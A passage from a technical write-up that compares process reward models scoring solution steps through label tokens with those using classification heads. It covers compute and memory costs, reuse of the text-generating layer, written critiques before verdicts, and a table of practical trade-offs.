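| Two label tokens, ten markers | 72,000 | Negligible |
| Qwen's two-layer head, ten markers | 129 million | 0.005% |
| Full vocabulary, ten markers | 5.4 billion | 0.2% |
| Full vocabulary, all 400 tokens | 218 billion | 8.4% |

To keep the computation at 0.2%, the software has to select the hidden states at the markers before it multiplies them by the unembedding matrix. The OpenRLHF loss reproduced in Baobao Algorithm Notes selects the markers after the model has computed logits at every position.

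For long solutions, memory may be a bigger concern than computing time. At two bytes per logit, the full-vocabulary logits for 10,000 tokens take up about 3 gigabytes. If the solution has 100 steps, keeping only the logits at the step markers reduces this to about 30 megabytes.

### What the model can do later

A label-token PRM keeps its text-generating output layer, so a developer can give it a new task without changing its architecture. The developer can also use this layer to get verdicts from the backbone before any PRM training, but these may be of little use. Li and colleagues had backbones without this training choose among 16 solutions to problems with images. Compared with generating a single solution, average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points with three InternVL backbones and fell by 1.2 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After training on soft labels, the InternVL models raised accuracy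 by 4.6 to 7.8 points over the same baseline.

A developer can also change the verdict words, or add a third verdict, by changing the training targets. An existing PRM would normally need some retraining, because it has learned to separate right from wrong steps through "+" and "-", and the logits of "Yes" and "No" may not separate them as well. Replacing the vectors for "Yes" and "No" with those for "+" and "-" would preserve the two-token scores exactly, but it would also change how the model uses "Yes" and "No" in ordinary text.

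The most useful extension is probably a written critique before the verdict, as in ThinkPRM and *Generative Verifiers*. With label tokens, the critique and the verdict form one text, so a single next-token loss can train both. Because PRM training can make the model worse at writing, a developer who plans to add critiques could start again from the original backbone or include a language-modelling loss from the beginning.

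A model with a classification head can also write a critique before scoring, as in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024). Chen and colleagues also keep BiRM's language-modelling head alongside its two new heads, although BiRM doesn't write critiques.

The advantage of label tokens here is therefore convenience. With a head, the developer has to store two output layers and usually needs a separate loss for the score. Text-generation servers also tend to return text without hidden states, so the program may have to run the model over the finished critique again to get the score. This pass processes all the tokens in parallel, so it should take much less time than writing the critique.

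| Practical matter | Classification head | Label tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | Class numbers | One target token per step |
| Soft labels | Cross-entropy or squared error | The same losses, applied to the two-token score |
| A second prediction | Another head | Another pair of tokens with its own softmax |
| Training software | A trainer that supports the head | Ordinary fine-tuning software for hard labels |
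| Settings in vLLM | The model's own class defines the head | The user identifies the marker and both labels |
| Critique before the score | Needs the unembedding matrix and the head | Uses one output layer for both |
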